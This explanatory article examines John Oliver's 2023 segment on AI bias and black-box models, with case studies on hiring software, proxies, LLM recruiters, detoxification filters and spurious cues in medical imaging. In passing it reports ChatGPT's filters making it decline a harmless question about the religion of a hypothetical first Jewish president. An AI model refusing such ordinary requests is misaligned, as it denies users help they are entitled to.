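# John Oliver's 2023 segment on AI bias and black-box models: its claims and the cases behind them

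## What John Oliver said about biased and unexplained AI

On 26 February 2023, the British comedian John Oliver devoted most of an episode of *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* to artificial intelligence. The show is a half-hour American satirical news programme that HBO has broadcast on Sundays since April 2014, and most of each episode covers one subject. This was the second episode of the tenth season. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI had released three months earlier, prompted the segment. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and announced an AI-powered version of its search engine, Bing. Google was about to launch a rival chatbot called Bard.

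Oliver mentioned jobs, cheating in schools and artists' rights, but argued that nobody could properly address those worries without first confronting some problems "baked into" the way AI works. Two transcripts record his remarks on these problems: Scraps from the Loft's *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the whole segment, and KM4S's *The AI explainer you didn't know you wanted, but you need*, which speech-recognition software produced from the video. Both contain errors, including "Blome-Wini" and "bloom weenie" for the surname of the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. Where the two agree, the wording is probably Oliver's.

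### From self-taught programs to explainable ones

Oliver began by explaining how the programs learn. A traditional program follows rules that a person wrote. Deep-learning programs get minimal instruction and massive amounts of data, and then "essentially teach themselves". Such a program contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. It produces an answer, and a training procedure measures how far the answer fell short of the goal and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats many times on the training data, which are examples such as past résumés or labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which exists only as the final values of the numbers.

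Oliver's example was a program that learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to break a wall of bricks. The program learned from its own games rather than from a stock of examples, and its makers gave it only the goal of winning. After 100 games it was using the bat to hit the ball, after 300 it outplayed humans, and after 500 it was tunnelling up one side so that the ball broke the bricks from behind. Oliver also praised a program that had learned from thousands of voice recordings to pick up signs of Parkinson's disease. Both successes support the claim that programs can find rules nobody gave them, but the same freedom also lets a program settle on a rule nobody wants.

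Oliver then turned to black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. He compared them to a factory that makes Slim Jims, an American dried-meat snack. We know what goes in and what comes out, but "what happens in between is a bit of a mystery". His example was the Bing chatbot that told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose it loved him, which Microsoft could not explain.

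He supported this step with an unattributed quotation, saying that "not even the engineers or data scientists who create the algorithm" can explain what happens inside it or how it reached a given result. The words are IBM's and appear almost exactly in its *What is explainable AI?* (2023), which now carries a publication date a month after the broadcast. The passage is older, since the consultancy PMsquare copied it, with the words "From IBM directly", in *AI Ethics & Explainability for IBM Analytics Practitioners* in January 2022. IBM wrote it to describe a problem to business customers, to whom it also sells AI products, and did not base it on a study. IBM did not take the 	passage to mean that explanations are impossible, and went on to describe techniques for tracing and explaining a model's decisions.

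If people cannot follow the route, Oliver went on, they will struggle to say where it went wrong. Finding the cause of an error often means going back to the exact information and parameters the program started from. He offered three cases:

- a chatbot that wrote a confident biography of a Belgian chemist who never existed, which led him to call such programs "the George Santos of technology", after the congressman who had invented much of his own life story;
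- a skin-cancer program that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy;
- a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after its software had failed to classify her correctly.

The ruler is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. Doctors include a ruler for scale more often when they photograph malignant growths than when they photograph healthy skin. The ruler and the crash are better evidence that errors are hard to foresee than that they are hard to trace, since investigators did find out what had happened in both cases.

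Oliver then turned to bias. Buolamwini had found that some of the most influential image collections in the field consisted mostly of men and mostly of lighter-skinned people, which she called "pale male data". The news clip Oliver showed linked this to tests in which pedestrian tracking for self-driving cars worked less well on people with darker skin. He argued that biased inputs lead to "biased outputs" in AI "across the board", especially in hiring. The chief executive of the job site ZipRecruiter estimated that algorithms read at least three-quarters of the résumés submitted for American jobs, and one report had concluded that most hiring algorithms drift towards bias "by default".

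The transcripts differ on the reason for that drift. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, the algorithms learn what a good hire is from past racist and sexist decisions. In the KM4S transcript, they "might learn" it that way, "for instance". Speech-recognition software mishears words but seldom adds qualifications, so Oliver probably said the milder version, which allows for sources of bias other than past decisions.

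Oliver's two hiring examples were an experimental Amazon tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and another company's model that singled out the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as the best signs of a good employee. He added that programs "find workarounds" even when their makers tell them to ignore race or gender. They can do this through a proxy, a permitted detail, such as a verb or the name of a college, that carries information about sex or race. Even if an employer deletes the applicant's sex from every record, the name of a women's college gives it away. Training keeps whatever helps to reproduce the past decisions, so a program can find a workaround without any cunning. Unlike a cue such as the ruler, a proxy may be quite informative, but the problem is that the information is about sex or race.

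ChatGPT was trained on the internet, which Oliver called a cesspool, and he cited the chatbot Tay as the precedent. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in 2016 so that it would learn how to behave by chatting with the site's young users. It first tweeted that humans were super and posted about National Puppy Day. Within a few hours it was posting about genocide and the Holocaust. In less than a day it went from "hello world" to "Hitler was right", and Microsoft pulled it. Tay is Oliver's clearest example of a system repeating the bad material it was given. It doesn't support his black-box argument, however, because the cause was obvious enough that he could leave the audience to guess it.

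He then argued that newer systems still had the problem and that attempts to correct them go wrong. Twitch, a streaming site, had temporarily banned an endless AI-generated parody of *Seinfeld* over a transphobic stand-up routine. After OpenAI added filters to ChatGPT, it declined to predict the religion of the first Jewish president of the United States. More seriously, a study had found that filtering toxic speech out of such systems can reduce their coverage of texts about marginalised groups and of the dialects those groups speak, so the filtering can harm the people it was meant to protect.

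Oliver concluded that the problem with AI "isn't that it's smart" but that it is stupid in ways we can't always predict, a line that most of the coverage repeated. Meanwhile, companies were using it to decide who gets a job interview and when a car should brake. Oliver said AI systems must be "explainable", so that people can understand "exactly how and why an AI came up with its answers". A system is explainable in this sense if someone can account for its particular answers in terms that a person can check. He said companies would resist opening their programs to scrutiny and the public might have to force them. He played a clip of Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a campaign group. Fox Cahn thought much of the hiring technology on the market was biased and illegal, but said existing American law gave no way to prove it. Oliver's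 model for regulation was the set of rules the European Union was then drafting, which he called "a good start".

This last step runs together different reasons for which a box can be black. IBM's sentence describes a calculation that people cannot follow even when they have it in front of them. VICE's *Scientists Increasingly Can't Explain How AI Works* describes something closer to indifference, with scientists who do not try to decipher a system as long as it gives them the outputs they want. Oliver's remark about reluctant companies concerns secrecy. A law can end secrecy, and it may cure indifference, but it does not make the calculation legible. Even open-source models, whose code anyone may read, remain black boxes in that respect, according to IBM's *What is black box AI?*

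### Present harms before the "AI apocalypse"

Oliver set aside the fear that robots will destroy humanity to focus on "more immediate dangers". He said this was because all AI then in use was narrow, meaning that it could perform one task or a small set of related ones. Some scientists thought general AI, which could act intelligently across many kinds of task, was at least a decade away, and others doubted it would ever arrive. Oliver was reporting opinions from early 2023, and the case for his priorities is stronger without these predictions.

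That case starts with harms that had already happened and did not depend on a machine ever matching a human mind. A self-driving car had killed someone, and software was sorting applicants. Most of the people affected did not choose the system, and a rejected applicant may never learn that one was involved, let alone be able to prove that it discriminated. They are also poorly placed to get attention. *John Oliver's AI Rant Continues*, in Analytics India Magazine, quoted Alex Hanna, a former AI ethicist at Google, alongside the segment. Hanna questioned how the technology would serve the most marginalised people, and said that big technology companies were concentrating on language models because these had impressed the venture capitalists who pay for them.

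A program that detects rulers instead of tumours has learned something its makers did not intend. Many worries about far more capable systems begin with the same kind of mismatch, though Oliver did not draw out this connection. Developing tests and legal duties for hiring software would be useful practice for handling those systems. None of this makes the danger from them small, and someone who thinks that danger is both likely and near could accept every example in the segment and still rank it above the problems Oliver described.

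### Reception

The people whose work Oliver had used, or their institutions, were pleased with the segment. MIT Media Lab (2023) posted a notice that it had highlighted the work on bias by Buolamwini, a former student. In *Last Week Tonight Today With John Oliver!*, Will Owen, the communications director at S.T.O.P., endorsed the argument about hiring and extended it to policing, where the group wants to prohibit police from using facial recognition, predictive policing and gang databases built on biased records. Owen also presented a preference for candidates named Jared as a general tendency of AI hiring technology, whereas Oliver had described one company's algorithm.

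Press coverage was mostly favourable. Design News' *John Oliver Nails It on AI* credited the programme with getting the subject right "for a non-tech broadcast", and SFist's *John Oliver Goes After SF-Based OpenAI and Its ChatGPT Product* (2023) approved of what it called a "fiery rant". The most substantive objection came from Analytics India Magazine, which said the black-box claim "isn't entirely true". It cited DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, two members of a laboratory for explainable AI in biology and medicine, who had described how researchers identify which input features affect a network's results and infer from that what is happening inside. This is evidence against the broad claim that nobody can say anything about how a network reached a result. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that nobody can follow the calculation itself, since the researchers infer what happens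 inside from inputs and outputs.

Oliver's later AI segments said little about opacity. The June 2025 segment was about mass-produced images and videos, according to Scraps from the Loft's *AI Slop*, and the April 2026 segment was about chatbots that harm their users. However, Military.com's *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026) reports a warning that the technology was "still poorly understood".

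### Three disputed claims

Nearly everyone who knows the field would accept that AI systems can pick up bias from their data or fail in surprising ways, but they disagree about Oliver's claim that learned bias is hard to remove. Deleting sex or race from the records fails when proxies for them remain, but that is the crudest fix. It is an open question how much better other fixes work and what drawbacks they have.

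Each failure that Oliver attributes to opacity may instead have come from a fault in the data, the goal or the engineering that would have done the same harm in a program anyone could read. If so, opacity would explain some of the difficulty of finding the fault, but not the fault itself.

Finally, Oliver assumed that explanations would fix these problems. For that to be true, someone must be able to produce explanations that accurately describe what the system did, and a regulator or a rejected applicant must be able to act on them. The explanations must also reveal something that would be missed by an outcome audit, which compares a system's results across groups without looking inside it.

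## Hiring software that learned from past discrimination

Oliver's account of Amazon's hiring tool goes back to Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Five people who knew the project told Dastin anonymously that Amazon had been building the tool since 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. It was supposed to search the web for people worth recruiting and rate them from one to five stars. One source said Amazon wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

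Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the models' ratings for software developers and other technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills most programmers share, such as writing code, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

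Dastin attributed the bias to the predominance of men among the applicants, but did not report exactly what the models had learned to predict. A penalty for the word "women's" requires either a gap in past hiring rates or a training method that scores résumés higher for resembling the typical one. If Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, a model trained to tell successful applicants from rejected ones would not have learned to mark down "women's", however few women applied.

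Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. The sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort people, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Oliver left out another reason for the closure. Because of problems with the data, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. The closure is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have removed the bias, since Amazon had little reason to keep repairing a tool that could not pick good engineers.

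Oliver also left out Amazon's statement that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Nobody has shown that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

### Why deleting a word is not enough

An invented example shows how bias can remain after the kind of edit Amazon made. Suppose 800 men and 200 women, all equally able, have applied to a firm in the past. The firm hired 25% of the men (200) and 10% of the women (20). The word "women's" is on 50 of the women's résumés. The firm hired 5 of those 50 women and 215 of the other 950 applicants.

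A simple screening model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. If the model looks at only one word, the weight depends on the odds of being hired, meaning the number of people hired divided by the number rejected. It is the natural logarithm of the odds with the word divided by the odds without it:

ln[(5/45) ÷ (215/735)] ≈ −0.97

The negative weight cuts the estimated odds to about 38% of what they would be without the word, even though the women who used it are as able as everyone else.

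Now delete "women's" from every résumé, and suppose that 400 of the men and 40 of the women used the word "executed".

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who used "executed" | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Men who did not | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Women who used "executed" | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Women who did not | 160 | 16 | 10% |

Within each sex, using the word "executed" does not predict hiring. But a model without data on applicants' sex pools men and women. The firm hired 23.6% of the people who used the word and 20.7% of those who did not, because 91% of the people who used it are men, compared with 71% of those who did not. The model therefore gives the word a weight of about +0.17. This effect is smaller than that of "women's", but it reaches more people, since 160 women lack the favoured word. With 500 models and 50,000 terms, Amazon's engineers had up to 25 million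 weights to check, and each could be too small to notice even if together they made a large difference.

In this example, the firm would do better to keep sex in the training data. The model would then attribute the whole gap to sex, and the weights for "women's" and "executed" would both fall to zero. The firm could then remove the bias by scoring every new applicant as if they were the same sex. This removes all of the bias only because the invented firm treated all women equally badly. If its managers had been especially hard on graduates of women's colleges, the names of those colleges would keep a negative weight.

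### Jared, lacrosse and bias "by default"

The story about Jared and lacrosse appears in Rieke and Bogen's *Help Wanted* (2018), a report for Upturn, an American research and advocacy group. Rieke and Bogen did not name the company, which sold résumé screening. They used the story to show what can happen when a model learns from biased judgements of who is a good employee. The company found the pattern in its own model, so the story is poor evidence that nobody can see what such software has learned. It probably helped that the pattern was absurd, since a preference for the word "executed" would be much easier to overlook.

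Some proxies are harder to dismiss because they predict what the employer cares about. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer that wanted to hire people who would stay a long time. The best predictor was how far people lived from work, which was also strongly correlated with race. Leaving distance out would make the predictions worse, but using it would carry the effects of segregated housing into hiring. An employer can't rely on a technical fix to decide which of these to prefer.

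Oliver's claim that most hiring algorithms drift towards bias "by default" is closest to the wording of Bogen's *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, a Harvard Business Review article. The Upturn report includes an important condition, that biases will arise by default "without active measures to mitigate them", and leaves open how well such measures might work. Rieke and Bogen also thought that some tools, with more transparency and oversight, might improve on human recruiters, whose record they called a "poor baseline".

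### Are human recruiters any better?

Experiments have found racial discrimination in American hiring. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black ones. A larger experiment, published in 2022, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that it found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans in 25 years.

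The best evidence that software can improve on this comes from *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), which reports a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a program to predict which applicants would pass its interviews, and in a random set of cases the program's predictions overrode the decisions of experienced screeners. Candidates whom only the program picked were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those whom the screeners also liked, and 18% more likely to accept the offer. Once hired, they were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The program increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and other people whom recruiters tended to pass over, and the productivity gains came from these candidates.

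It seems odd that a program could learn from biased decisions and end up less biased than the people who made them. Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters are inconsistent as well as biased. Suppose a recruiter has to choose between a strong candidate, who has a probability p₁ of passing the interview, and a weaker candidate from a favoured group, who has a probability p₀. The recruiter gets a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, has a bias b towards the favoured group, and is subject to random influences η, such as mood or the weather. The recruiter picks the strong candidate if

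r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

Suppose recruiters pick the strong candidate over the weaker one with probability q, and that strong candidates pass with probability p₁ and weaker ones with probability p₀. The records only show who got an offer, so strong candidates appear as successes at a rate of q·p₁ and weaker ones at a rate of (1 − q)·p₀. A program that favours whichever type has more successes will correct the bias if q·p₁ is larger. For instance, suppose strong candidates pass 60% of the time and weaker ones 30%. If recruiters pick the strong candidate 40% of the time, the rates are 24% and 18%, and the program learns to prefer strong candidates. If they do so only 20% of the time, the rates are 12% and 24%, and the program copies the bias. If they almost never do so, the records contain almost no evidence that the bias was wrong.

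Cowgill's program also learned from interview results rather than from the screeners' choices. The invented firm above recorded only whom it hired, so a program trained on its records could not learn that the women were equally able, however inconsistent the firm's choices were. The experiment covered one company and one occupation, so it shows that software can beat human screeners but not that it usually does. Cowgill points out that a program can give inexperienced candidates a negative weight and still help them, if human screeners penalised them even more. By the same reasoning, we can't tell from the Amazon tool's penalty on the word "women's" whether women would have done worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters.

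Another argument for software is that it is easier to test. An auditor can give a program the same résumé thousands of times and change only the name, but a recruiter would remember the first copy when reading the second. Mullainathan has argued on similar grounds that bias is easier to detect and fix in algorithms than in people.

However, an audit can miss bias if it averages over too many jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million real applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. A company called pymetrics scored all the applicants on online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The games involve no names, verbs or colleges. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random profiles in its database, and it tried to remove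 bias from every model.

American regulators' rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of that of the most successful group. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, 10.62% of positions showed a statistically significant failure of the four-fifths rule for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may have inherited a lack of diversity among the employers' current staff. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026).

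The unequal selection rates show that large gaps remained in some jobs despite a vendor's efforts to remove bias. They do not prove that the software treated equally able people differently, and the study did not test whether the games predict good work. Software from a single vendor can also repeat its mistakes across employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, which is more than chance would produce. In the 2022 experiment with fictitious applications, by contrast, the rejections were consistent with companies deciding independently.

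### Language models as recruiters

Employers have also started to screen applicants with large language models, which have learned from general text rather than one firm's records. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen of these models in much the same way that economists had tested employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The only difference was that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

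OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in the experiment with human employers. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap. Other companies' models were consistent with this pattern. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White ones. Most of the newer models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Gao and colleagues suspect that the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text first overcorrected the bias and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

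Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps. Models showed almost no bias when given a simple hiring task and an instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, despite the same instructions against discrimination. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

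Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College names may signal more than race, but this looks like the proxy problem from the Amazon case with the bias running the other way.

The two studies agree about which groups newer models tend to favour, but not about the size of the gap. The difference may come from how much context the models were given. Gao and colleagues gave them only a short profile and the firm, job title, location and date, which is closer to the simple task on which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. Neither study tested GPT-5.4-mini in a realistic setting, so its good result may not hold there.

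Other audits also suggest that the direction of the bias can vary. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, stated each candidate's sex or race outright and varied the wording of the job advert. In six small models, words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White candidates. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models and found them 14.46% more likely to hire women overall, but most recommended lower pay for women than for men with the same résumé. Asking the models to be fair did not reliably help.

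### Removing bias from inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on artificial texts about people of different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
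3. Find the midpoint, m, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint.

If v is the original list of numbers and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far it lies along the direction, the new list is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m)u

This removes the difference along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex and applied the edit throughout the model. This reduced the gaps to below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all. It also reduced the gap between the colleges, even though the artificial texts had signalled race explicitly. The edit seems to interfere with the conclusion the model draws from many clues to a person's race, whereas deleting a word removes only one of those clues.

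The edit modestly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the model. This is strong evidence that bias is not always hard to remove once a model has learned it. But Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on four models whose internal numbers are public, in simulated hiring, and for two races and two sexes. An employer that rents a closed model over the internet cannot make this edit itself.

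### The side effects of toxicity filters

Attempts to correct a model can also introduce new bias. Oliver's example, which he did not name, was *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained a fairly small language model on text from the web. They then trained other versions after removing documents that an automatic classifier had rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents.

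The filter reduced toxicity as measured by the classifier. When the researchers had each model continue harmless prompts 25 times, the chance that at least one continuation counted as toxic fell from 44% to 17%. But the filtered models were also worse at predicting text in general, especially text about marginalised groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, whereas the filtered models did worse on those about female actors. Their predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English more typical of White Americans.

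The cause was probably the classifier's training data. According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), the examples of toxic text used to train such classifiers often contain African-American English or mention minority identities, so the classifiers learn to treat these as signs of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found the word "gay" in 30.2% of the passages from their most strictly filtered model that the classifier still rated as toxic. Human raters checked the passages from heavily filtered models that scored highest for toxicity and judged most of them harmless.

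Oliver's joke that this solves racism by "erasing minorities" exaggerates, since the models could still write about these groups, though less well. The study predates ChatGPT and did not test OpenAI's filters. According to the study, better classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

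## Misleading cues, missing data and design errors

Like Oliver's skin-cancer program, the toxicity classifiers that treated the word "gay" as a warning sign had learned a spurious cue. Oliver's examples from the road have different causes. Pedestrian detectors that work less well on dark skin were probably trained on too few images of dark-skinned people, and Uber's engineers had not designed their system to account for jaywalkers. If opacity is the reason AI fails unpredictably, it should have played a part in each case.

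### The ruler in the photograph

A team at Stanford University built the skin-cancer program by taking a network that could already recognise everyday objects and training it further on 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer*, published in *Nature* in 2017, reports that the program performed about as well as 21 board-certified dermatologists on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. One test compared common skin cancers with benign growths called seborrheic keratoses, and another compared melanomas with ordinary moles. The program had to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, so Oliver's contrast between malignancies and "healthy skin", as Scraps from the Loft records it, is wrong.

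The *Nature* paper doesn't report the ruler effect. One of its co-authors, Stanford dermatologist Roberto Novoa, described it a year later in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, saying that the program was "more likely to call it cancer" if an image contained a ruler. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a letter that Novoa co-signed, made the same point in words close to Oliver's.

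No one seems to have published a figure for the size of the effect. Outsiders can't measure it because the team did not release its training or test images, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out. Retellings have nonetheless made the claim stronger. Novoa's "more likely" became "way more likely" in Oliver's version, and Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a network that was "actually" looking for a ruler, though a network that did nothing else could hardly have matched the dermatologists.

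To see how the fault arises, suppose the training data contain images of 500 malignant and 500 benign lesions, and a ruler appears in 300 of the malignant images and 100 of the benign ones.

| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| No ruler | 200 | 400 | 33% |

A program that looked only for rulers would classify 700 of these 1,000 images correctly. At a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, and where 100 lesions in 1,000 are malignant, the same program would call every lesion cancer. It would be right only 10% of the time, because a ruler that appears in every picture doesn't distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

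A real program would combine the ruler with the lesion's appearance. In the training data, rulers are three times as common in malignant images (60%) as in benign ones (20%), so a ruler should triple the odds of cancer, provided it is otherwise unrelated to how the lesion looks. If a lesion's appearance suggests a 20% chance of cancer, or odds of 1 to 4, a ruler raises the odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. In the new clinic, the program triples every patient's estimated odds for no reason, and many people with harmless moles get a false alarm.

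The ratio of three is realistic. In a rough count of a popular public collection of skin images, *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found rulers in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, a ratio of 2.6. The networks trained on these images for the paper learned to use the rulers as a cue.

This calculation doesn't depend on the program being a black box. A program that added up visible weights would give the ruler a weight of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and raise just as many false alarms. But the fault is harder to find in a black box, because a person reading visible weights would probably notice one labelled "ruler" and could remove it before any patient was affected.

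The usual test also fails to reveal that a program relies on rulers. Developers typically set aside some of their images, train the program on the rest, and measure its accuracy on those they set aside. Both sets come from the same doctors with the same habits, so rulers are associated with cancer in both. A program that ignored rulers could even score lower, because they help predict cancer in those images.

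The cue helps the program partly because it reveals what a doctor thought. As *CAMEO* (2026) explains, clinicians "measure the lesions that worry them". Even in a clinic where the cue still worked, the program would partly be repeating the doctor's suspicion, which is of little use as a second opinion.

### What happens when the cue is changed

Experiments on other programs provide figures that the Stanford case lacks. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial program, already approved for sale, on images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, then on the same images with scale bars digitally added in the styles of six manufacturers. Without a bar, the program correctly identified 87.9% of the moles as benign. Four of the six bars reduced that figure to between 0% and 43.9%; with the worst,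 the program called every mole a melanoma. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. Only the bar differed between the images, so it must have caused the additional errors.

The violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin has a similar effect. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), a program correctly identified 84.1% of moles as benign without ink around them, but only 45.8% with it. Cropping the pictures to remove the ink raised the share to 97.2%, and the program still caught all the melanomas.

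These errors lead to unnecessary checks for healthy people, but a misleading cue can also make a model miss a cancer. Rieger and colleagues found coloured patches in about half of the benign images in the public collection and in none of the cancerous ones, and their network learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that misdiagnoses rose significantly when Nauta and colleagues inserted such patches into images of malignant lesions.

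X-rays can also contain misleading cues. Researchers usually score programs that read X-rays by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a program for detecting collapsed lungs that scored 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Doctors insert the drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the program did better on patients who had already been diagnosed than on those who might still need a diagnosis.

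Radiographers put labels on X-rays to mark left and right or to identify themselves, and these labels can also help a network predict the diagnosis. Physics World reports an experiment by Paul Yi and colleagues, who trained three networks on 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. The network trained on whole images scored 0.844, and covering the labels raised the score slightly, to 0.857. A third network, trained on the labels alone, still scored 0.638, so the labels carried some information about which patients had something wrong with them.

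Covering one cue doesn't always work well. A team led by researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained models to "predict" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, though a knee contains no plausible sign of either habit. They were using differences between clinics and X-ray machines that happened to correlate with differences between patients, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When the researchers removed one such difference, the models used another. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, called this "pernicious". Amazon's engineers faced the same difficulty when they edited individual words out of their hiring tool.

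### Do current medical models still do this?

Larger and more recent models still have this problem. A March 2026 review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, covers foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. It describes a test of 20 such models for examining tissue samples, using 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by tissue type. When the testers deliberately correlated centre with diagnosis in the training data, models that picked up more of the centres' technical cues tended to make more errors.

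*CAMEO*, from September 2026, still lists rulers among the recurring false cues in skin images, along with the tone of the healthy skin around the lesion. If doctors photograph one diagnosis more often on light skin, a model can treat light skin as evidence for that diagnosis.

A better network design does not seem to be the remedy either. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* summarises a comparison across four large chest X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust when the source of the images changed, and the main cause of failure was the data.

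In nearly all these cases, researchers found the cue by changing the images and checking how the model's answers changed. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that this behaviour is well documented but the mechanism inside the models is not. As of October 2026, its authors knew of no earlier work that had located the part of a medical vision transformer responsible for relying on a false cue. Examining a model's internals could also mislead because, as the March review points out, a model may hold information about the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the suspected cue, keeping the medical content the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

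### "Pale male data" and pedestrians

Buolamwini's phrase "pale male data" refers to collections of face images. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined two collections that researchers used to test facial analysis. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, while women with darker skin made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. A program could fail on nearly all of these women and still get a good overall score.

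Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. This outcome audit worked on closed products whose code and training data the researchers had never seen. It also led the companies to improve their programs. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

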